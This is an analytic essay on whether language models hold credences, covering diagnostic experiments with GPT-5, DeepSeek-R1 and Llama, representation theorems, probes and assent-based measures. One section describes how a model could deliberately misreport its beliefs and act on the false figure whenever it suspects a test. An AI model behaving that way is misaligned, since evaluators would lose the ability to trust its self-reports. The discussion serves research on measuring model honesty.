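The group tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real data from a hospital and a US health survey. For the other two, an expert in pediatric medicine built probabilistic models that link symptoms to causes. Each task had 200 cases, and the group repeated each case five times.

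One prompt described a patient and asked for the probability of the condition. A separate prompt gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not make a decision, the group counted this as deferring.

These choices are quite close to reports, because the prompt defines "Yes" to mean that the patient is likely to have the condition and mentions no treatment or consequence of being wrong. A model could pass by making one estimate and expressing it in two ways, without weighing any outcomes. We would learn more if a stated probability also explained a choice with consequences, such as a programming agent's decision about which file to search for a fault.

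The group tested sufficiency by estimating how much information a model's choice gave about the truth once its stated probability was known. The estimate was significantly above zero in all 16 pairings of model and task, ranging from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes to 0.42 for Llama on crying infants. Strictly speaking, no model's stated probabilities fully summarized the information behind its choices on any task.

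To see how much this matters in practice, the group trained a statistical predictor of whether each patient was ill, first using the stated probability alone and then using both the probability and the choice.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the choice |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

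The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairings, and for most models the average reduction was small. It varied widely between tasks. On heart disease, adding the choice produced a reduction for every model, including 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. On fever, the average reduction was only 2%.

The repetitions may partly explain the stricter result. The five answers about one patient share the same true diagnosis, so a measure that compares similar data points could count repetition as information. In the prediction test, the group guarded against this by keeping all of a patient's answers together in either the training or the test data.

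Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. The group adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often patients were really ill, and the choices still carried extra information in every pairing.

Models did better on monotonicity. The group sorted the cases into five bins by stated probability and had a computer search for values of dₐ that made m rise by as much as possible at every step. In 9 pairings, m clearly rose throughout. In 6, including every pairing with diabetes, the results were compatible with m staying flat somewhere. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition, and only slightly.

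A model can do well on one of the two conditions and poorly on the other. On crying infants, Llama's choices followed its stated probabilities with the largest monotonicity margin of all 16 pairings, but they also revealed the most information that those probabilities left out.

The group also checked whether stated probabilities changed when the prompt told the model it would be scored by squared error, as in the Brier score. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the typical change was 0.07, less than the typical variation of 0.09 in its answers to the original prompt. For Llama, the change was 0.22, more than twice its usual variation of about 0.10. If Llama has a stable credence, at least one of these prompts is a poor way to measure it.

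*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studies decisions that depend on an unknown with two possible states. It finds that stated probabilities are relatively good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models. The averages for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fit this conclusion, but the results on heart disease suggest that each new subject should be checked separately.

### Whether the stated probabilities fit together

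A model can satisfy both conditions even if its stated probabilities violate the laws of probability, because each test covers only one unknown at a time. The group therefore checked separately whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other.

Suppose a model says that a patient has a 30% chance of diabetes. It also says that she has a 60% chance of being physically active, and that her chance of diabetes is 20% if she is active and 50% if she isn't. Her overall chance should then be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32, or 32%, which differs from the model's stated 30% by 2 percentage points.

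The group measured such errors relative to the stated probability and compared them with the errors of a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. The language models' errors were usually much larger, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the tests of choices didn't necessarily do well on this measure.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) had found similar problems earlier. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, they checked models' judgments against equations that any set of probabilities must satisfy, and found that the judgments often violated them in the same systematic ways as people's. When they asked about the same event repeatedly, the models' answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do.

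These errors matter because Savage's axioms imply that an agent's credences obey the laws of probability. If a model's stated probabilities violate those laws, they can't all be the credences that his theorem would derive, however well each one predicts the model's choices. The group accepts that an agent could sincerely hold beliefs that violate the laws, so it treats this check as separate from the other two.

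### Working out what errors cost a model

If we accept stated probabilities as credences, we can use them to estimate what a model values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this in May for the same four models and four tasks. They gave each model a cost F for a false alarm, a cost M for a missed case and a cost D for deferring. The expected costs of the three actions are then

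- (1 − p)F for diagnosing the illness
- pM for ruling it out
- D for deferring.

For example, if a false diagnosis costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5, a model should rule out the illness when its credence is below 0.125, diagnose it above 0.5, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues used a random utility model to find the costs that best explained each language model's choices. They then counted how often the language model had picked the action with the lowest expected cost under those costs, and repeated the count with the costs it had reported.

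| Model | Matches with fitted costs | Matches with reported costs | Matches with fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models are fairly consistent but describe their own goals badly. Both claims need some qualification. The fitted costs have an advantage because they came from the same choices that the score counts. A model that nearly always defers, as models did in some settings, can also get a high score easily. The prompt for reported costs asked what the costs *should* be in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A model could answer that sensibly while using different costs itself, just as a cautious doctor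 might recommend a bolder policy for a hospital.

The last column is weak evidence about belief, because a model given the probability in the prompt only has to compare that number with a threshold. GPT-5 with high reasoning did this perfectly, but when it had to form its own estimate, its choices matched only about three quarters of the time.

The number also changed how the models made decisions. They deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if accurate probabilities replaced its own and its costs stayed the same. These predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they re-estimated the costs from the new choices, the correlation rose to 0.75, which is unsurprising because those same choices produced the improvements. But the negative correlation is a problem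 for attempts to separate belief from value by stipulating probabilities. Karni and Schmeidler's method works only if a stipulated chance doesn't change the agent's values, and here it apparently did.

Stated probabilities can also change when a model is told how bad each error would be. They shouldn't change if the model keeps belief and value apart, because a patient is no more likely to be ill when missing the illness would do more harm. But when the prompt included this information before asking for a probability, the answers typically moved by 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model, compared with about 0.1 between repetitions of the plain question. The new probabilities also did worse on a test of sufficiency for every model except Llama.

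When the prompt specified which costs to use, the models' fitted costs usually moved towards them, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the stated probabilities could have distorted the fitted costs. Adding random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average moved the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five stated probabilities for each case moved it by less than 2%. The estimates are therefore robust to random errors, but systematic errors could still distort them. If a model always stated odds of illness four times as high as its real odds, the fitted relative cost of a missed case would be only a quarter of the one that guides its choices.

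### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

Helzner found in his simulations that credences are hard to separate from utilities without stated probabilities. His July 2026 method therefore concentrates on sensitivity, written α. He assumes that choices follow the formula for token probabilities, with expected utilities in place of scores and α in place of 1/T. If α is 0, the agent chooses at random. As α grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

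Helzner prefers this to grading decisions by their results, because a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. The sufficiency test uses results only to check whether a model's choices are better informed than its stated probabilities. If they are not, the model passes, even if it is wrong about most patients.

In experiments on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, temperature had a structured effect on sensitivity to expected utility in two of the four combinations of model and task. The data didn't support such an effect in the other two. Even a clear result would not confirm that a model's stated probabilities are its credences, because the model could be highly sensitive to expected utility calculated from credences it never states.

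### What a model could pass without believing

If a model passes both of the Carnegie Mellon group's tests, we can't distinguish it, on the cases tested, from some near-rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. The group describes passing as closer to failing to refute the model's report than to proving it true.

Because the tests allow any utilities, they barely constrain the scale of the stated probabilities. Suppose a model always states odds of illness four times as high as its real odds, so that it says 0.5 when its credence is 0.2. Patients with equal credences still get equal stated probabilities, and those with higher credences still get higher ones, so a model that would pass with its real credences will also pass with the inflated ones. Adding more diagnoses of the same kind would never expose the inflation, because of the familiar trade-off between credence and utility.

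A model could state the opposite of what it believes. Suppose it says 0.9 whenever its credence is 0.1, and 0.1 whenever its credence is 0.9, but still makes sensible diagnoses. An agent who believed the stated probabilities and wanted to get every diagnosis wrong would make the same choices. Such utilities are absurd, but the tests don't exclude them.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* cites a 2025 report by Arka Pal and colleagues that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. But whether an action conflicts with a stated belief depends on the model's goals, so we have to assume something about those goals to show an inconsistency. If a model says that an event is 70% likely and then bets against it at even odds, it contradicts itself only if it is trying to win.

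A safer test compares bets on the illness with bets on coins, where the prize for each is a library for a school. It assumes only that the library is worth the same whether or not the patient is ill. A model whose stated probability is 0.5 but whose credence is 0.2 should then prefer a bet on a coin sequence with a probability of 0.3 to a bet on the illness. Neither of the Carnegie Mellon studies included bets like this.

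Deliberate deception is harder to detect. The group warns that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. A model that says 30% for every patient but still diagnoses the ones it knows are ill will fail the sufficiency test, because its choices reveal information it left out of its stated probabilities. A more careful liar would also choose as if the false number were true whenever it suspected a test, including when we offered it libraries and coins.

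## Whether fitting a credence function shows that a model has credences

Suppose we have run every test described so far on a language model, including bets on libraries and coins, and a single credence function fits all its choices. We can then predict its next bet. It's a further question whether the model *has* those credences, in the way that a person can be fairly sure it will rain. Someone who thinks so might argue as follows:

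1. The model's preferences satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem.
2. If an agent's preferences satisfy those axioms, there is exactly one probability function P that, with some utility function, represents the agent as maximizing expected utility.
3. If P represents an agent in this way, P describes the agent's actual credences.
4. Therefore, P describes the model's credences.

Experiments might one day support premise 1, and premise 2 is the theorem (assuming Savage's convention about utility). Premise 3 is an extra assumption that nobody has proved. Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, call it *Representation Accuracy*.

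A sceptic about language models might argue in the opposite direction:

1. An agent has credences only if it has preferences from which a theorem could derive them.
2. The model has no such preferences.
3. Therefore, the model has no credences.

Savage's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy his postulates, so it doesn't establish the sceptic's opening premise either. Both arguments therefore need a philosophical claim about what credences are.

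### The same preferences with different beliefs

Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences that fit a probability function also fit belief functions that violate the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. In his example, we replace each probability P with

b = 9P + 1

so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. We also replace expected utility with a different rule of choice. For each state, the agent multiplies the utility by b, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. This gives

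Σₛ (b(s)u(s) − u(s)) = 9 Σₛ P(s)u(s)

which is nine times the expected utility, so the two rules rank every set of acts in the same order.

Suppose Iris can take a ferry, which is worth 10 to her if the sea is calm and 0 if it is rough, or a bus, which is worth 6.8 either way.

| | Belief in calm | Belief in rough | Value of the ferry | Value of the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and expected utility | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 6.8 |
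| Zynda's beliefs and rule | 7.3 | 3.7 | 63 | 61.2 |

Iris takes the ferry on either description. But in the second row her beliefs in calm and rough add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so they aren't just probabilities rescaled to run from 0 to 10. With these beliefs, she takes the ferry only because her rule of choice includes a subtraction. Without it, the ferry would be worth 73 and the bus 74.8, so she would take the bus.

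An obvious reply is that b and P differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. For this example the reply seems right, because b preserves comparisons of differences. Meacham and Weisberg give a function for which it fails:

f = 1/(1 − P) − 2

with f infinite when P is 1. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become −0.75, 0 and 3. The two steps were equal, but now the second is four times as large as the first. An agent with these beliefs can still make all of Iris's choices by weighting each utility by (f + 1)/(f + 2), which is just P again.

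According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda accepts that all these functions describe the same state of mind and concludes that only what they have in common is real. On this view, it can be a fact that Iris thinks a calm sea is more likely than a rough one, but not that she thinks it is *much* more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because we could no longer say that one person is more confident of something than another is, and we would lose some explanations of how people choose. Nobody has to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney as the likelier alien takes a moment, presumably because those credences are close. When two credences are close, habit may also decide which bet a person takes.

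The same losses would matter for language models. We couldn't say that one model is more confident than another in a diagnosis, or that a model is overconfident. But how much reasoning a model writes before choosing might be evidence of how far apart its credences are, much as deliberation time is in people.

In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott extends Zynda's example and proposes an account of when two representations are merely different ways of describing the same thing. He argues that without such an account, it isn't clear what someone who believes in real credences is claiming. If Iris's beliefs did nothing except combine with her utilities to produce choices, it would be hard to say what the difference between P and f could be. But if the strength of a belief also affects how surprised she is or how long she deliberates, those effects might favour one description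 over the other.

### Why a theorem doesn't define credence

In Zynda's example, the probability function may still be one correct description of the agent. Meacham and Weisberg argue that it may not describe the agent's mind at all. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one.

Their other example is Sherlock Holmes, who begins as an expected utility maximizer. A blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. Holmes is now confident that one plan would endanger Irene Adler and places a high value on endangering her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him his old credences because his preferences haven't changed.

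Meacham and Weisberg respond to the objection that no mind could be like this, since beliefs and desires have to show up in preferences somehow. They reply that the theorem doesn't provide this assumption, and they consider several versions of it.

The boldest version, that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and fully determine their credences, conflicts with much of what we know about people. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off her desk, because her choice reflects fear as well as belief. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get more satisfaction from the first bargain, but if we adjust the utilities whenever a choice looks irrational, utility becomes whatever is left of preference once we have taken out belief, and it is trivial that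 people maximize it.

One could claim more modestly that the theorem is approximately right about people, but Meacham and Weisberg answer that prospect theory and similar theories approximate people's choices better. One could also claim only that *if* someone's preferences satisfied the axioms, the theorem would describe her credences. No evidence supports or contradicts this, because we have never met such a person. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. Perhaps they wouldn't, but they might instead have those desires and the willpower to resist them.

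Finally, we could define "credence" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Representation Accuracy is then true by definition, but we need a reason to think that this number is what we wanted to know about. Most people violate the axioms, so on this definition they have no credences. The advice to maximize expected utility also becomes empty, because it applies only to agents with credences, and those agents already follow it.

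Some of this evidence concerns only people. A language model need not share our fear of cockroaches, and training of the kind Andrews proposes might make its choices far more coherent than ours. But such training would do little to support Representation Accuracy. Coherence that nobody trained for would be better evidence, because if a developer penalizes conflicting choices until they disappear, we should expect coherent choices whether or not the network contains anything like degrees of confidence.

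### Why a theorem doesn't justify the norms

Philosophers have also used representation theorems to argue that rational agents must have credences that obey the laws of probability, a view called *probabilism*, and must maximize expected utility. They start from the claim that our preferences ought to satisfy the theorems' axioms. According to Meacham and Weisberg, it follows only that we ought to be *representable* as expected utility maximizers.

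They illustrate the gap with a man called Jones, who has a glass of aged whisky in front of him. Drinking it would maximize his expected utility, given his own credences and utilities, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences might be exactly those of a puritan who maximizes expected utility, in which case they satisfy every axiom. We can criticize him only if we also require his preferences to fit his *actual* credences and utilities.

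Representation Accuracy would close the gap, but we have seen the problems with it. We could instead conclude only that people ought to act *as if* they maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the assumption that our preferences should satisfy the axioms, so we wouldn't need the theorem.

Christensen tries to keep the representation theorem without defining credences in terms of preferences. He proposes a norm called *Informed Preference*, which says that if you are more confident in B than in A, you ought to prefer a prize if B is true to the same prize if A is true. Savage's definition implies that a man who bets on the brown egg doesn't think the white egg is more likely to be good, whereas Christensen allows that he may think so and still bet on the brown egg, but counts him as irrational if he does.

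Christensen argues for probabilism on the grounds that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, that our credences ought to fit those preferences as Informed Preference requires, and that only one credence function does so, a probability function P. Meacham and Weisberg object to the last step. Informed Preference concerns only which of two events we are more confident in, so any function that orders events in the same way as P satisfies it, including their function f. Savage's theorem guarantees that P is the only probability function that fits the preferences, but it doesn't rule out functions that aren't probability functions.

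The argument could still support the weaker conclusion that the order of an agent's confidence should have the same three properties as Savage's ranking of events. Meacham and Weisberg don't find this version appealing either, but it would exclude some rival theories of rational belief.

Christensen's approach fits the practice of measuring a model's beliefs better than Savage's definition does, because it lets us treat bets as evidence of credences that exist independently of the bets. But we then have to assume that the model bets rationally, and we can't check this without some other way of finding out how confident it is.

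### Choosing the best description

Defenders of the inference from fit can reply to Zynda that probabilities with expected utility are simpler than b with an extra subtraction, or f with a fraction. Scientists often prefer the simplest of several hypotheses that fit the data, and it isn't obvious why psychology should be different.

Appealing to the simplest description is a reasonable answer to Zynda, but a weaker one to Meacham and Weisberg. The example stipulates that the simplest description of Holmes's choices is wrong about his mind. Which description is simplest also depends on what we are trying to describe. "A tireless teller" describes a cash machine well if we consider only how it handles withdrawals, but badly if we also consider that it can't make conversation or recognize a regular customer.

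The philosopher David Lewis took this wider evidence into account in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), where he asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes and wants. Lewis answers that Karl has whichever attitudes best satisfy certain principles. One is that they should make Karl's behaviour reasonable. Another, the principle of charity, is that they should be roughly the attitudes that someone with his history ought to have. Lewis thought of decision theory as a systematic version of what we all take for granted about belief, desire and choice, so credences and utilities play a large part in his account.

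Charity excludes some of the descriptions that choices alone allow. In the last section, a model's sensible diagnoses could also have come from an agent that believed the opposite and wanted to be wrong. Lewis would reject that interpretation, because nothing in the model's history would lead it to have those beliefs or such an odd desire. Charity might also help with state-dependent utility, because we would need a reason to suppose that giving a library to a school is worth four times as much when a stranger is ill.

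The principle of charity is harder to apply to a language model than to Karl. We know roughly what a person who has looked out of the window ought to believe about the rain. A model has read millions of claims alongside their denials, and some of its training rewarded pleasing answers rather than true ones. It's even less clear what a model ought to want. The principle may therefore determine the model's credence that Lima is further south than Darwin, but leave it quite unclear what credences the model has about its own shutdown.

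Representation theorems also matter less on Lewis's view than they do in the inference from fit, because betting behaviour is only part of the evidence, along with what a model has learned and everything else it does. If a credence function fits a thousand bets but makes no sense of the model's behaviour as a programming agent, a function that fits the bets less closely may be the better interpretation.

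### Beliefs without preferences

The sceptic assumes that credences require preferences. In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen Buddhist monk who seems to be a counterexample. He believes that the mountain he is looking at is Everest and not K2, and he holds some of his beliefs more firmly than others. But he is indifferent between all things, so he has no preference between a bet on Everest and a bet on K2. If such a monk is possible, an agent can have credences without any preferences from which to derive them.

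The monk violates Savage's fifth postulate, so the theorem doesn't apply to him. As with Konek's two people in nirvana, we can infer nothing about his beliefs from his preferences, but it doesn't follow that he has no beliefs.

A defender of the preference-based view could answer that the monk would still prefer to bet on Everest if he came to want a dollar, and that his belief may amount to no more than this disposition. But whatever made him want money might also change his beliefs. If he stopped being a contemplative, for example, he might start to worry about whether he has the right valley.

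The defender could also deny that the case is possible as described. A monk who walks around a boulder apparently prefers not to hit it. If we remove every such preference, it is less obvious what makes his belief about Everest firm rather than tentative. Eriksson and Hájek propose treating degrees of belief as basic instead of defining them by their effects on choice. Even so, the monk's confidence could show up in other ways, such as how surprised he would be if a guide told him the mountain was K2.

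The closest case among language models is probably one that has only had its initial training on text. Given "The highest mountain on Earth is", it assigns a much higher probability to "Everest" than to "K2", and there is little reason to think it wants anything. A programming agent that looks for another way to finish its task whenever something goes wrong is a much worse example.

However, Eriksson and Hájek stipulate that the monk has beliefs, while we are asking whether the network has any. The example can be used against a sceptic who infers "no credences" directly from "no preferences", but it gives no positive reason to attribute credences to the network.

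Unlike the monk, a model can be given an aim in its prompt ("you want the school to get a library") without changing the network's weights. A defender of the preference-based view can then see how it bets, and repeat this with many other aims. If the same credences emerge every time, the defender can say that the network was disposed to act on them all along. But each prompt may create a character with its own beliefs instead of revealing something the network already had. For example, if the aim sounded medieval, the network might bet as a medieval monk would.

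The defender could instead accept that the network has no credences, just as an atlas contains a lot of information about mountains without believing any of it. This position is consistent, but it has the odd implication that if a short prompt is enough to make the network prefer libraries, the prompt would also give it beliefs about Everest, even if the part of the network that represents mountains worked exactly as before.

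We may not need an all-or-nothing answer. An agent with only a few preferences could have credences within broad limits, as we saw with incomplete orderings. A preference-based theorist can therefore say that a model has a credence in rain between 0.4 and 0.6, but no more precise than that. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if the model's preferences don't constrain its credences at all.

### Mental states and constructs

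Part of this dispute is about what "credence" means. Keeling and Street distinguish two views. *Mentalists* think credences are real mental states that, together with utilities, cause an agent's behaviour. *Behaviourists*, who are common in economics, think credences are formal constructs that we derive from an agent's choices. For a behaviourist, the inference from fit to credences is nearly trivial, and Holmes's old credences are still his because they still fit his choices.

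Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models are mentalists. These researchers seldom use choices as evidence. They also hope that a model's confidence will give them insight into how it processes information, which a construct that causes nothing couldn't do. And many of them want to build honest models. Whether a calibrated probability reflects what the model thinks wouldn't matter if we only wanted useful forecasts, but it does matter if we want to know whether the model is telling the truth about itself.

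On this reading, a model's credences would be the same kind of state as a person's, though realized in circuits rather than neurons. The simplest way to explain this is *functionalism*, which holds that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. Keeling and Street point out that we can accept functionalism about credences without accepting it about feelings, so a model could have credences even if it experiences nothing.

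They consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. The most promising argument is that credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model can navigate a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. It might do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, or by using statistical patterns it learned from text that are good enough for the task.

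Some evidence for credences comes from inside the networks. While a network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers have trained *probes*, which are small separate models, to predict from the activations alone whether the sentence is true. The probes do better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that this information needn't come from a belief. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could use those instead. A representation of truth also needn't include a degree of confidence.

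Their assessment dates from July 2024. Models have since become far more capable, which gives credences more to explain, but success at harder tasks doesn't by itself show whether a network uses degrees of confidence. Coherent bets could provide evidence if a credence function derived from them also predicted how the model behaved in unrelated tasks. It would then be harder to believe that nothing in the network corresponded to that function. This would be an inference to the best explanation, which Meacham and Weisberg's objections leave open. The evidence would be the successful predictions, though a representation theorem would help to state the hypothesis they support.

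### Looking for belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we can pay a model to reveal its beliefs and would rather start with its internals. We know less about a model's preferences than about a person's, but we can read every number in the network, change any of them, and restart the model in the same state as often as we like. They therefore look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that helps determine the model's output. They propose four standards for counting a representation as belief-like.

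| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation mostly matches the truth on subjects the model knows. | It marks "Paris is in France" as true. |
| Coherence | Its contents fit together logically. | A confidence of 0.8 in a claim comes with 0.2 in its negation. |
| Uniformity | The model represents truth in the same way across subjects. | A probe trained on geography also works on chemistry. |
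| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output. | If we change the mark on "the bridge is closed", the model recommends a different route. |

The better a representation satisfies these standards, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Savage's theorem, by contrast, does not apply if even one of its postulates is violated. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no suitable representation, in which case they think it probably wouldn't be very useful to describe models as having beliefs.

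Accuracy isn't enough, because a probe might detect something that merely correlates with truth, such as whether a sentence resembles something people often write. Requiring uniformity and coherence makes this less likely. For example, a probe that detects familiarity will probably get "Paris is not in France" wrong, because the sentence resembles a familiar true one. The use requirement addresses a different problem, that the information is present but doesn't affect what the model does.

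Getting a precise credence from a probe is harder than using one to tell true sentences from false ones. An output of 0.7 may mean only that 70% of the sentences with similar activations in the probe's training data were true. In that case the 0.7 is the probe's estimate, and the network might contain only a crude mark for "probably true". To find a credence, we would want to show that the network itself treats a sentence scored 0.7 differently from one scored 0.9, for instance by accepting bets on them at different odds.

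Herrmann and Levinstein's standards don't mention preferences, but one of them, use, still depends on action in a broad sense. We expect a change in the mark on "the bridge is closed" to change the recommended route because we assume that the model is trying to recommend a route that works. A model playing a saboteur might send the driver to the bridge *because* it was closed. So we need some idea of the model's aim before we can say whether it uses a representation as a belief. That idea can be much less than a complete preference ordering, and the medical decisions in the last section provide one way to test it from the outside.

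### Credence from assent

In "Are Language Models Rational?" (2024), Thomas Hofweber, Peter Hase and colleagues start from what a model is disposed to agree with. They call the link between credence and agreement the *Minimal Assent Connection* and use it to read the strength of a model's belief directly from its token probabilities. Suppose we ask whether Lima is further south than Darwin, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18. If we count only those two answers, its credence that Lima is further south is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8.

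This gives us a number without any bets, and it would apply to a model as indifferent as the monk. But it assumes that a model's probability of assenting measures its confidence, and people's confidence doesn't show up that way in how often they assent. A woman who is 80% sure that Lima is further south won't say "yes" 80% of the times we ask her. She will probably say "yes" or "I think so" every time. We need a reason to think that the assumption holds for models.

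If a network is trained only to predict text, the number may instead reflect how common a belief is among writers. Suppose 80% of the people who write about some popular myth believe it. A network that predicts their writing well should give "yes" a probability of about 0.8 when asked whether the myth is true, even if it represents the myth as false. Training a model to answer truthfully makes this explanation less likely, but the model might still say "yes" because users like to hear it. Hofweber and colleagues themselves hold that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others.

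Keeling and Street's objection that token probabilities belong to pieces of text also matters here. "Is Lima further south than Darwin?" and "Is Darwin further north than Lima?" ask about the same proposition, but a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.65 after the other. We could average over many wordings, or require the answers to agree before we attribute any credence.

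Assent is also an action, even if nobody samples the answer, and it reveals belief only when the speaker is sincere. So Hofweber and colleagues' account still requires the model to have a stable tendency to affirm what it takes to be true. This is a single disposition, whereas Savage's theorem requires preferences between infinitely many acts. But a model trained to please its users might lack that disposition.
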